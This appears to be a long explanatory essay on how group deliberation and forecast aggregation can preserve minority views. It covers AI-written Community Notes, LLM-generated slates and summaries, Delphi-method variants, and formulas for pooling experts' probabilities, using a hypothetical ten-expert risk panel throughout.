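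There are good reasons for a strict rule on publishing notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID and vaccines entirely accurate, and other research in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Readers on both sides might trust the notes less if one camp could publish them alone. However, a missing note doesn't mean the post is true.

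### Notes that an AI writes

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose Community Notes, while human raters still decide which ones to publish. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, report that their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes published in June 2026. Of the posts with a published note, 42% had only AI-written notes.

The AI writer is designed to avoid wasting raters' time. One model predicts which posts could get a published note. Others draft several notes, and further models reject drafts that raters are unlikely to find helpful. After submission, another model monitors the ratings and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed. Outside AI writers also have an incentive to be selective, since X lets them submit 50 notes a day if their net success rate is 10% and 500 if it is 20%.

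This makes the system more productive, but it adds a filter before the human vote. The AI writer might not submit a true note if one camp would reject it, just as the Habermas Machine's simulated election can remove a warning before any group member reads it. A human volunteer can still submit the note, but nobody outside the company learns about the drafts the AI drops.

AI can also make people more willing to consider an unwelcome fact. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters in the political center rated the AI notes about 0.10 higher on the 0-to-1 scale. Raters' comments suggest that this was because the AI notes used more neutral language and better sources, so tone may account for some of the resistance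 to human notes.

The advantage shrinks toward both political extremes, and faster on the right. Li and Bakker's model puts it at about 0.10 for a rater at −0.5, on the left, but only 0.01 for a rater at +0.5, on the right. X also published a smaller share of the AI notes, 13% against 18%, probably because they usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

### Slates that give each group a share

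A platform can return several statements that each represent some of the participants, instead of ranking statements by how many sides accept them. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, call such a list a slate and have an LLM write it. Chooi and colleagues point out that this approach can protect minorities without finding common ground in every statement. Unlike the proportional veto core, a slate can give a minority its own statement.

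With *n* participants and *k* statements, each statement has to represent *n*/*k* people. The process repeats three steps until the slate is full:

1. The LLM looks for a group of *n*/*k* people who could agree, and writes the statement that makes the least satisfied of them as happy as possible.
2. The software assigns the statement to the *n*/*k* people who are likely to rate it highest.
3. Those people leave the pool, and the process continues with everyone else.

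Fish and colleagues prove a guarantee for this process, assuming the LLM writes the best possible statements and predicts ratings perfectly. If all members of a group of at least *n*/*k* people would rate the same statement "excellent" or better, then at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate "excellent" or better. The same holds for every other rating level. No such group can be ignored entirely, but the guarantee covers only one of its members.

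With *k* statements, a group must make up at least 1/*k* of the participants to be protected. Five statements protect groups of 20% or more, ten protect groups of 10% or more, and a hundred protect groups of 1% or more. A smaller group may still get a statement, but it isn't guaranteed one.

On the ten-expert panel, each statement in a slate of five represents two experts. Eight of the nine experts who say 0.1% would pair off first because they agree. The last statement would have to represent both the ninth of these experts and the tenth panelist, who says 20%, so it would probably be a vague compromise. With ten statements, the tenth panelist gets one alone, but the other nine statements are nearly identical. A shorter report could include the majority's view once, labeled as held by nine experts, followed by the tenth panelist's view.

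A later paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), offers a way to avoid the long list. It assigns each statement a size, such as its length, and limits the total size of the slate. A statement that takes up 1% of that limit needs the support of only 1% of the participants. In a report of 2,000 words, ten people out of a thousand could claim 20 words, enough for "The backup system shares a power line with the main one, so one fault could stop both." The paper also shows that some protection remains when the LLM makes mistakes, though the guarantee weakens as the errors grow.

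Fish and colleagues tested their method on abortion policy, using it to turn the opinions of 100 US residents into five statements. GPT-4o predicted people's ratings with an average error of just under one point on a seven-point scale. A fresh sample of 100 people then rated the five statements. The software matched these people to the statements in groups of equal size, and 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", while only one felt less than "well" represented. This is a good result for five short texts, but the experiment didn't test how well the method represents a minority of 1%.

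Gelauff describes a randomized trial by Venkat (2024) in which participants felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice method than by Polis's own. This approach may be hard to scale up to protect very small groups, however. For large populations, Fish and colleagues let the LLM work from random samples, and the sample size in their proof grows with at least the fourth power of *k*, the number of statements. Going from five statements to a hundred therefore multiplies the sample size by at least 160,000. This is a worst-case bound, and real opinions may need far smaller samples.

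### What LLM summaries leave out

The simplest method is to ask an LLM to summarize all the comments, with no votes and no guarantee that the summary represents them all. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a benchmark for testing how well this works. It contains 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions about topics such as tariffs, tipping and health insurance. It also includes 4,500 judgments of AI-written summaries by other participants, who wrote down their own opinions before judging.

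The researchers used these judgments to train a smaller model, DeliberationJudge, that predicts how well a summary represents a given opinion. Its scores correlated with human judgments at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next-best AI judge. They used it to score summaries by 18 LLMs. The results on minorities are therefore a model's estimates of how people would judge the summaries, and with a correlation of 0.48, those estimates could contain substantial error.

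To study people with minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI has changed people's lives. They asked each person whether their view differed from that of most Americans. People who said yes got lower scores for representativeness, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The scores run from 0 to 1, and 0.08 corresponds to about 0.6 points on the five-point scale the human judges used.

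Software also identified semantically rare opinions, meaning texts that differ in content from others on the same side or topic. These scored 0.03 lower than the others on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI, while randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from everyone else by only 0.001 to 0.002. The average gap across all ten original questions was 0.036, and it was similar for every LLM, from 0.031 to 0.040, so switching to a better model is unlikely to solve the problem.

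Of the people who either saw themselves as a minority or held a rare opinion, fewer than 10% did both. One self-declared dissenter wrote that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and that more data was needed, a fairly common view. One person with a rare opinion credited tariffs with restarting conversations about race, and another used AI to help ferment kombucha, but neither saw themselves as a minority. A summary for a minister can safely omit the kombucha comment. The software may rate the tenth expert's warning as equally unusual, and a low score doesn't show which omission matters.

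Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then stopped improving. An opinion's place in the list made no meaningful difference in the February 2026 version of the study, although descriptions of an earlier version report an order effect. Moving dissenting comments to the top of the list is therefore unlikely to help them.

### Ways to keep small minorities in

The most obvious remedy is a quota. A slate is a kind of quota, and the abortion trial suggests it works for groups large enough to earn a statement. Zhu and colleagues think fairness constraints could help LLM summaries too, but they didn't test any. A quota also needs someone to decide who counts as a minority, and that choice strongly affects which views are preserved. Zhu and colleagues' results show that reserving space for self-declared dissenters would leave out most of the semantically rare opinions.

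Links from a summary to the original comments let readers check that someone said what the summary reports. Polis goes further, because its reports consist of comments participants wrote, and conveners can publish the votes. That openness allowed Gelauff to find that the groups can't be reproduced. Zaghouani's plan to link each clause of an LLM summary to its sources is still untested.

However, a summary can't link to a comment that it ignores, so a platform would also need to check whether the summary covers each comment. DeliberationJudge already scores summaries this way, and a platform could use it to give a human editor the 20 comments with the lowest scores. Most of them might be about kombucha, but the editor would at least see the one about the backup system.

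A separate minority report avoids competition for space in the main text. Polis's lists of comments for each opinion group are similar, but they cover only the two to five groups that the software identifies. A group of ten among a thousand would need another way to have its views included, such as the right to submit a short dissent if enough people sign it. None of these studies tested whether decision-makers read such reports or act on them.

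Showing people a draft and letting them object is the remedy with the best direct evidence, and it gave minorities more weight in the Habermas Machine's statements. The evaluations of slates and LLM summaries didn't include this step. Fish and colleagues asked a new sample to rate the slate, and Zhu and colleagues asked new participants and a model to rate the summaries. These ratings show whether a summary suits people with similar opinions, but only the person who wrote a comment can confirm that the summary gets it right. With thousands of participants, a platform could send the draft first to the people whose comments it seems to cover worst and to anyone who says they disagree with the majority.

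## The Delphi method and its versions that keep disagreement

In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers the same questions several times and sees a summary of everyone's answers before each new round. The experts answer separately and don't know who gave which answer. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the early 1950s, and researchers now use it in fields from medicine to energy policy. Like a draft from the Habermas Machine, the summary gives dissenters something to respond to, and it also shows them how far their answers are from everyone else's.

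### Classical Delphi, round by round

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three features of the method: anonymity, controlled feedback and a statistical group response. Controlled feedback means the organizers decide what the experts learn about each other's answers. The statistical response is a number calculated from the final answers, usually the median (the middle answer), so the experts don't have to agree. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) illustrates the procedure with a forecast of the world's population in 2000.

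1. Each expert writes down an estimate and rates their own competence on the question from 1 to 4.
2. The organizers send back the median and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers. The experts can revise their estimates, and they give their reasons.
3. The organizers send the new median and range with a summary of the reasons for high and low estimates. The experts say which reasons they find unconvincing, and why.
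4. The experts see the latest numbers, the counterarguments, and a description of majority and minority opinions. They give a final estimate, and the median of these is the panel's answer.

So a minority's reasons do reach the other experts in the last two rounds, but the panel's answer is still a single number.

In RAND's first Delphi study, seven experts answered five questionnaires, about a week apart, estimating how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. Their first estimates ran from 50 to 5,000, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Brown reports that the ratio of the largest estimate to the smallest fell from about 100 in the first round to about 3 in the last. But the experts still disagreed about which industries to bomb, and steel was the only one on everybody's list, so anyone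 who saw only the final estimates would have thought the panel agreed far more than it did.

Dalkey tested the method on students, mostly from UCLA, with questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. After one round of feedback, the group median became more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. In a small comparison with face-to-face discussion, Delphi groups did better on 13 of 20 questions, which could be chance. Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell in which students forecast 16 economic indicators. Delphi was more accurate on 13, and the students' usual methods were more accurate on 2.

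Feedback may not fully explain these results. Brown describes an earlier RAND trial in which one group got feedback and another answered the same questions twice without it. Feedback narrowed the answers more than repetition alone did, but after two rounds it hadn't made the group's estimates more accurate.

### Where the pressure to converge comes from

Anonymity removes some of the normative influence that Asch's subjects felt. A junior engineer can contradict a famous professor without either knowing who the other is. But the organizers usually know who said what, and dissenters can still see from the median that most of the panel disagrees with them. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, conclude from the psychological literature that both normative and informational pressures toward consensus remain. Panelists may also take stated confidence for expertise, which can give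 some of them higher status again. In a similar experiment reported in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, people saw only a summary of the group's answers but still influenced each other substantially.

Dalkey measured this influence by comparing how far people moved their answers with how far those answers had been from the median and from the truth. Among people equally far from the median, those farther from the truth moved more, so knowledge had some effect. But the "pull of the median" was much stronger than the pull of the truth.

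Feedback still helped on average, which Dalkey partly explains. People who kept their first answer tended to be closer to the truth than those who changed theirs, and when the others moved toward the group, they usually moved in the right direction. Moving toward the group helps a panel whose outliers are mostly guessing, but it would hurt one whose outlier has read an accident report that nobody else has seen.

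Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. Their spread shrank more than their errors did, so the same amount of agreement was weaker evidence of accuracy after feedback than before it.

Some versions also give outliers extra work. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a procedure in which experts whose answers fall outside the interquartile range have to defend or reconsider them. On the minister's panel, that applies only to the tenth expert, who can use the defense to tell the others about the backup system. But an expert who is short of time can avoid writing a defense by changing the answer to 0.1%. Brown's version is fairer because every expert gives reasons.

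Dissenters can also leave. If the tenth expert stops answering after round one, the panel's average falls from 2.09% to 0.1% although nobody has changed their mind. Vicente Oliva (2026), in *The art in policy Delphi practice*, reviewed 164 studies and warns that long questionnaires reduce response rates from round to round. She recorded how many people each study invited and how many finished, but those counts can't show whether dissenters left more often than others. A Delphi report could show this by comparing the first-round answers of those who left and those who stayed.

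The organizers must also decide when to stop. Holey, Feeley and colleagues note in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* that the criteria are often subjective. Many studies stop when the spread of answers falls below some threshold, such as a narrow interquartile range. The minister's panel would pass that test in round one, because the middle half of its answers are all 0.1%. The study would end before anyone had asked the tenth expert why the risk might be 20%. A better rule is to stop when answers are stable, meaning they have largely stopped changing. The panel can then finish divided, and the organizers can report the split.

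### How conformity alone can look like consensus

Organizers have many formulas for measuring consensus, and conformity can raise the score on most of them. In a 2015 simulation, Birko, Dove and Özdemir, in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, had a computer play experts who rated questions from 1 to 10 over three rounds. The first ratings were random. Between rounds, the software looked for clusters of similar ratings and moved each expert toward the nearest one:

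new rating = *c* × cluster average + (1 − *c*) × old rating.

Here *c* is the group conformity index. An expert with *c* = 0 never changes position, and one with *c* = 1 adopts the cluster's average.

Suppose nine experts rate the plant's danger at 2 and the tenth rates it at 8. With *c* = 0.5, the tenth expert's rating falls to 5 in round two and to 3.5 (which the software rounds to a whole number) in round three, even though that expert has heard no arguments.

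The researchers varied *c* from 0 to 1 for 20 simulated experts. The share of expert pairs with identical ratings changed by as much as 48 percentage points, and Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, changed by 0.50. The simulated experts knew nothing about the questions, so their agreement was not evidence about the answers.

The width of the interquartile range depended little on conformity, but it varied by about 3.6 points on the ten-point scale as the panel grew from 6 to 50 experts. Whether a study "reaches consensus" under a fixed threshold may therefore depend on how many people the organizers invited. The simulation doesn't show how much real experts conform, and it leaves out reasons, as Birko and colleagues acknowledge.

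### Do reasons move people toward the truth?

Circulating reasons as well as numbers is an obvious remedy if numbers alone make people conform, but it didn't make answers any more accurate when Dalkey tried it. Two groups answered the same questions over three rounds. In one group, people whose second answers fell outside the first round's interquartile range wrote down their reasons, and everyone read a summary before round three. The other group saw only medians and quartiles.

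That result may reflect the task more than the value of sharing reasons. A student guessing the number of telephones in Africa knows little that the others don't. The tenth expert's accident report is more like the missing good points in the hidden-profile experiments, where one person's information could change which answer the evidence supported.

Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, argue that researchers should ask when people change their minds for the better. They call this virtuous opinion change, a term they derive from Dalkey's idea that the truth exerts a pull. To measure it, they count the answers a person changes from wrong to right and subtract those changed from right to wrong. Someone who makes two changes of each kind scores zero.

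In their experiment, 252 participants answered ten yes-or-no forecasting questions, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. For each answer, they gave a reason and stated their confidence. They then saw 6 to 18 answers from other people, with reasons, and could revise their own. The researchers had collected these answers beforehand and always selected them so that two thirds contradicted the participant. For some participants, everyone on the same side gave the same reason, while for others, each side gave three different reasons.

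People rarely changed their answers, revising only slightly more than one in ten even in the conditions with the most changes. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly balanced out, so accuracy didn't improve overall. Neither group size nor the variety of reasons affected accuracy. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, but not more accurately.

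Every participant saw reasons, so the experiment doesn't compare reasons with bare numbers. On eight of the ten questions, most people were right to begin with. The artificial majority therefore often pushed them toward a mistake, and keeping their original answers was usually wise.

Participants kept about nine in ten of their answers when an anonymous majority disagreed with them two to one, which is reassuring for dissenters. But the minister's tenth expert is outnumbered nine to one, and Bolger and colleagues point out that real Delphi panels tend to change their answers much more than these participants did. They suggest that the yes-or-no format may be one reason. A person who says "yes" has to give up the whole position to change their answer, whereas an expert who says 20% can move to 15% and then 8%. So asking for probabilities helps to prevent cascades but also makes it easier to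 give in gradually.

Evidence on such questions is scarce partly because studies of real panels need many participants. Bolger and colleagues calculate that comparing panels of five with panels of nine would take 840 people. If each participant instead sees answers collected in advance, one person can stand in for a whole panel, and the same comparison needs 120 participants plus perhaps 60 people to supply the answers.

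### Versions that look for disagreement

By 1970, Murray Turoff, one of the Delphi method's developers, wanted something other than consensus from it. His policy Delphi brings together people with different stakes in a decision and explores where their positions diverge. As Vicente Oliva describes it, a steering group runs the study, a panel answers, and the end users receive the results. The panel still answers anonymously over at least two rounds, but the questions bring out alternative scenarios and the assumptions behind each position. A policy Delphi on the plant could succeed even if it ended with two incompatible recommendations.

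This gives the steering group a lot of influence, because its members choose the questions and write the summaries. If they ask only how likely the catastrophe is, they may never learn that the real dispute is about the backup system. They may also have to brief panelists who aren't specialists, and Vicente Oliva warns that a briefing can turn into indoctrination. She recommends that organizers document what they tell the panel and why. She also finds that studies often neglect how confident panelists are, although the strength of a minority view depends largely on that confidence.

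The argument Delphi focuses on panelists' reasons. Panelists propose arguments and respond to each other's, and the list of arguments is itself a result. The encyclopedia entry *Delphi method* notes that this version is hard to computerize, because software would have to resolve, combine and evaluate arguments. One online version avoids this problem by asking panelists to support each estimate with an argument from a shared list or to add a new one. The software then sorts the list by how many people chose each argument. This keeps long lists manageable, but a lone dissenter's argument would appear near the bottom because it had only one vote.

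In Petri Tapio's disaggregative Delphi, the organizers group similar final answers into clusters and write a scenario for each cluster, instead of calculating one median for the whole panel. They also separate the future that panelists expect from the one they prefer. An expert who wants to close a plant may think an accident there is very unlikely, and a single scale would not distinguish the two judgments.

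Two technical choices decide whether a small minority gets its own cluster. The first is the minimum cluster size. Birko and colleagues recommend counting a second cluster only if it has at least half as many members as the largest. If a panel of ten splits seven to three, the three dissenters would not count as a cluster. The rule makes sense in a simulation, where it keeps a few stray answers from drawing in everyone nearby, but a report on a possible catastrophe needs to allow clusters with only one member.

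The other choice is the scale. On an ordinary scale, estimates of 0.01% and 1% are less than one percentage point apart, so software would probably put them in the same cluster, even though one risk is 100 times the other. On a logarithmic scale, which measures ratios, they are far apart. Dalkey found that first-round answers to the almanac questions followed a logarithmic pattern, as if the students were thinking in ratios. A logarithmic scale would also suit estimates of rare disasters.

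Some researchers now use ordinary Delphi surveys to find out whether consensus exists, and study the groups that experts split into when it doesn't. Birko and colleagues call such a split dissensus, or clustered consensus. They quote Adelson and Aroni, who wrote in 1975 that disagreement shows where there may be problems and where more information may be needed. On that view, the questions that experts disagree on most may be the most useful ones in a survey.

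Real-time Delphi drops the separate rounds. Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, already described a version in which a computer compiles the answers immediately. In 2026, Steiner, who helped develop the Durvey platform, described a current version in which experts see the group's average, the spread, their own position and other people's comments as soon as they submit their answers. If the organizers allow it, experts can revise their answers at any time.

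Showing the spread is better than showing only the median, but experts who arrive at different times see different results. The first few can shape what later ones see, much as Ann and Bob shaped Carol's choice in the cascade example. Durvey lets organizers hide the results until a set number of people have answered and choose whether participants can see each other's comments. Both settings matter to dissenters, because participants may be able to "like" comments, and a warning that convinces only one expert won't get many likes.

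### The same panel in three reports

Suppose the minister's ten experts go through a Delphi study and all keep their original estimates. What she learns depends on the version.

| Version | What the minister reads |
|---|---|
| Classical | "The median estimate is 0.1%. The middle half of the estimates are all 0.1%." |
| Policy | "Nine experts put the risk at 0.1% because they consider the backup system independent of the main one. One puts it at 20% because a single fault could stop both. The panel recommends either licensing the plant now or checking for a shared fault first." |
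| Disaggregative | "Scenario A (nine experts, 0.1%): the two systems fail independently. Scenario B (one expert, 20%): one fault stops both." |

The classical report doesn't show the tenth expert's dissent, even though the expert never gave in. Its median would be the same whether the expert had said 2% or 90%. In a panel of ten, it takes three dissenters to widen the interquartile range and five to move the median. Dalkey writes that the statistical response ensures that every member's opinion is represented. The tenth expert's opinion is represented in the sense that it counts as one answer above the median, but the minister can't see that.

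Adding the highest and lowest estimates would take almost no effort and would at least show her the 20%. The other two reports also include the reason for it, and the policy version includes what she could do about it.

### Letting a language model write the summaries

The slowest part of a Delphi study is reading the experts' comments and summarizing them between rounds. Steiner notes that comments on Durvey appear at once, while the researchers' analysis comes later. An LLM could remove that delay, but Zhu and colleagues found that all the LLMs they tested wrote summaries that represented unusual opinions worse than other opinions. Omitting an opinion does more damage between Delphi rounds than in a final report. If the summary after round one leaves out the backup system, nine experts revise their answers without knowing about the problem, and the next summary describes a panel that seems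 unconcerned about it.

Outliers could check the draft summary first, as in a large consultation. Organizers could also test the LLM with Bolger and colleagues' method. One group would read other people's reasons in the original wording, and another would read the LLM's summary of them. The organizers would then count how many answers in each group improved and how many got worse.

Bolger and colleagues also allow for chatbots as panel members. If five chatbots were added and all answered 0.1%, the tenth expert would be outnumbered fourteen to one instead of nine to one, so the feedback should at least count people and models separately.

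## Combining experts' probabilities by formula or by discussion

A Delphi study usually ends with a median, but organizers can combine experts' probabilities in other ways. Combining them with a formula is called pooling. Four common formulas, applied to the same ten estimates from the minister's panel, give answers that differ by a factor of almost 300. Experts can also discuss the evidence and agree on one answer, and some procedures combine discussion with a formula.

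### Four formulas and four answers

The linear pool is the average of the experts' probabilities. If all *n* experts count equally,

pooled probability = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*.

The logarithmic pool is a geometric average. For a yes-or-no event, it is easiest to work with odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The formula multiplies everyone's odds and takes the *n*th root:

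pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

Both formulas can also weight some experts more than others. Extremizing is an extra step that pushes a pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. The table uses a power of 1.5.

| Formula | Nine say 0.1%, one says 20% | Same panel, but one of the nine says 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2.09% | 2.08% |
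| Logarithmic pool | 0.17% | 0% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized | 0.007% | 0% |

The extremized answer is about one in 14,000, which is lower than any expert's estimate. If the minister read only that number, she would think the panel was far less worried than any of its members actually is.

A single zero forces the logarithmic pool to zero, because the pool multiplies the experts' odds together. Very small probabilities have a milder effect. If one of the nine says one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the logarithmic pool halves, to 0.09%, while the linear pool hardly changes. A lone expert who is sure of danger has much less influence on this panel. Even if the tenth expert put the risk at 99.9%, the logarithmic pool would rise only to 0.4%, compared with 10.1% for the linear pool.

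### What each formula preserves

Statisticians have tried to choose between formulas by listing the properties a good formula should have. Unlike extremizing, the linear and logarithmic pools preserve unanimity, so if every expert says 3%, the pooled probability is 3%.

Another property is external Bayesianity, which means that when experts agree on the strength of new evidence, updating before pooling gives the same result as updating after. Suppose the backup system fails a test, and everyone agrees that this multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by ten. The logarithmic pool rises from 0.17% to 1.7% in either order. The linear pool gives 17.6% if the minister pools first and then updates, but 8.0% if the experts update first and she then averages their new probabilities.

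The gap exists because the failed test is also evidence about the experts. The tenth expert considered a failure more likely than the other nine did, and so deserves more trust after it happens. Updating the 2.09% has the same effect as raising the tenth expert's weight from 10% to about 24%. Averaging the experts' updated probabilities with the old equal weights leaves out this evidence about the experts.

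The linear pool does better on marginalization, which requires that if a catastrophe can happen in two mutually exclusive ways, their pooled probabilities add up to the pooled probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the nine experts assign 0.01% to a shared fault and 0.09% to other causes, and the tenth assigns 19% and 1%. The linear pool still gives a total of 2.09%. The logarithmic pool's total falls from 0.17% to 0.14%, although nobody has changed their estimate of the total risk. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a proof that no formula can satisfy both external Bayesianity and marginalization. It also reports the objection that a group's pooled beliefs needn't behave like one person's.

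For questions with more than two possible outcomes, the linear pool is the only formula that preserves unanimity and bases the pooled probability of an event solely on the experts' probabilities for that event, according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021). Ignoring their other probabilities can waste information. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The answers about extraterrestrials may show that one professor deserves no weight on the residence question, but a linear pool with fixed weights doesn't use them.

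The median can fail marginalization badly. Suppose three experts each give a 10% chance to a different kind of accident and rule out the other two kinds. The median for each kind is zero, but the median for any accident occurring is 10%. A panel that asks separately about each kind would therefore report no risk.

### When each answer is right

The minister can't tell from a list of properties which number to believe. More usefully, *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out how experts' reports would have to arise for each formula to give the correct probability.

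The linear pool is right when one of several rival models of the world is true and nobody knows which. Tammet and colleagues give the example of a question about "Cambridge" where the probability of a yes is 30% if it means the English city and 80% if it means the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the probability of a yes is 55%. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues similarly for averaging when two experts say 1% and 10% and you don't know which to trust. The average is 5.5%, while the logarithmic pool gives 3.2%.

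The minister's panel is divided between two models, one in which the backup system fails independently of the main system and one in which both can fail together. The linear pool's 2.09% is correct if there is a one-in-ten chance that the tenth expert has the right model. If an engineer finds that the two systems share a power line, that chance rises, and the pool should move toward 20%.

**Independent evidence.** If each expert has separate evidence, the odds should multiply. Two experts who start from 50% and each reach 80% on independent grounds jointly justify 94%, more than either of them believes. When the experts start from some other shared probability, the formula has to remove the duplicates, so that the starting point counts only once. For *n* experts who all started from odds *o*₀,

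pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ) / *o*₀^(*n* − 1).

Suppose everyone on the panel started from 0.1%. Nine experts have learned nothing that changed their minds, while the tenth has read the accident report. The formula gives 20%, the tenth expert's own estimate, which is the right one for the whole panel. Now suppose they all started from 1%. Each of the nine must have found separate, reassuring evidence strong enough to cut the risk to a tenth, and the formula gives about one in four billion. That figure is far too low if the nine have all read the same safety study. The ten final estimates are the same in both cases, so the minister can't choose between these answers without knowing what each expert has seen.

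The logarithmic pool avoids counting the same evidence more than once. Tammet and colleagues describe two test runs of a system, one with 12 failures in 20 tasks and the other with 18 in 20. Pooling the two resulting probability distributions logarithmically gives the same answer as a single run with 15 failures in 20, which is sensible when the runs may overlap. The formula is also exact when two experts have independent evidence and each reports the square of the odds their own evidence justifies. If the ten experts have read the same documents and differ only through errors of judgment, 0.17% is a reasonable answer.

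The pooled answer is poor if only one of the ten experts has read the accident report. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) discusses Dietrich and List's condition for private information, which requires that when one expert learns something new, the pool changes as much as it would if every expert had learned it. Multiplying the experts' odds meets this condition, but a logarithmic pool does not. In a logarithmic pool of ten equally weighted experts, evidence that multiplies one expert's odds by ten raises the pooled odds by only 26%.

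All four formulas put the panel's estimate of the risk far below 50%, so each would lead to the same decision if the minister acted only on likely events. Tammet and colleagues warn that checking forecasts with such a yes-or-no test can hide large differences between formulas. If she acts on any risk above 1%, whether she acts depends on which formula is used.

### Why anyone would extremize

There is a good argument for pushing a pooled forecast further from the base rate (extremizing), even beyond every expert's estimate. If each forecaster knows only part of the evidence, each will stay closer to the base rate than someone who knew all of it, and so will their average. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves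 that, in its model, a small amount of extremizing can worsen a pooled forecast but is more likely to improve it.

For rare events, it matters which direction extremizing moves the average forecast. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) describes a region where it rains on 20% of days. If forecasters' average for tomorrow is 30%, their information suggests that rain is more likely than usual, so the forecast should go up. Extremizing away from 50% would lower it, so it is better to extremize away from the base rate. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, also extremize away from the starting probability. They prove that this gives a substantially better worst-case guarantee than averaging alone if each additional expert's information adds less than the last.

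If the base rate for the panel's catastrophe is 0.1%, extremizing away from that rate with the same power of 1.5 raises the logarithmic pool's estimate from 0.17% to 0.23%. The usual version, which extremizes away from 50%, lowers it to 0.007%. Because nearly all estimates of catastrophic risk are below 50%, the usual version will nearly always weaken a warning, even when the warning is the only new information anyone has.

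### Cooke's classical model

All the pools in the table give the ten experts equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model, the best-known form of structured expert judgment, tests the experts first and uses the results to set their weights. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the procedure in detail.

1. Experts answer seed questions from their field. The organizers know the true values, or will know them soon, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert usually gives three numbers: a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.
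2. These numbers divide the possible values into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should fall in them. The organizers compare these shares (*p*) with the actual shares (*s*) over *N* questions by calculating 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*).
3. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It runs from 0 to 1.
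4. An information score rewards narrow ranges. It measures how concentrated the expert's distribution is compared with a flat one over the whole range of plausible values.
5. Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information, but experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get zero.
6. The organizers form a linear pool with these weights. They usually choose the cutoff at which the pool itself would score best on the seed questions.

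Suppose an expert answers 20 seed questions. If two true values fall below the expert's 5th percentile, two fall above the 95th, and the rest split evenly around the median, the calibration score is about 0.62. If four fall below and four above that range, the score is about 0.006, roughly a hundredth as high. Information scores vary much less, so experts can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

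Weighting experts by their scores on seed questions can give a lone expert most of the weight. If the tenth panelist scores 0.62, the other nine each score 0.006, and all give equally narrow ranges, the tenth gets 92% of the weight. The pooled risk is then 18.4%, or 20% if a cutoff of 0.01 removes the other nine. If the scores are reversed, the same cutoff removes the tenth and the pooled risk is 0.1%. But the backup system may still be unsafe even if the expert who doubts it scored badly on the seed questions. Twenty questions also can't show whether an expert can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, since they test only how often the truth falls outside much wider limits.

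#### Does performance weighting work?

Most of the evidence favors performance weighting over equal weighting. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, describe a cross-validation by Eggstaff and colleagues that used 62 expert studies. For every possible division of the seed questions, Eggstaff's team set the weights on one part and scored the resulting pool on the other. Performance weighting did better overall. This is a stronger test than scoring a pool on the same questions used to set its weights, which would bias the comparison toward performance weighting.

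Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analyzed data from 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Pooling the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and then taking the median improved predictions by 46% over simply averaging the experts' medians. Weighting experts by performance raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the gain came from using the full distributions, which requires no judgment about who is best.

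Differences between experts in the same panel can also be due to chance. In an earlier draft, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) tested the hypothesis that such differences are random. They calculated that if they rejected it for all 49 studies, they would expect about ten errors. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite a related objection from Bolger and Rowe that the weights are uncertain. Equal weighting avoids this problem.

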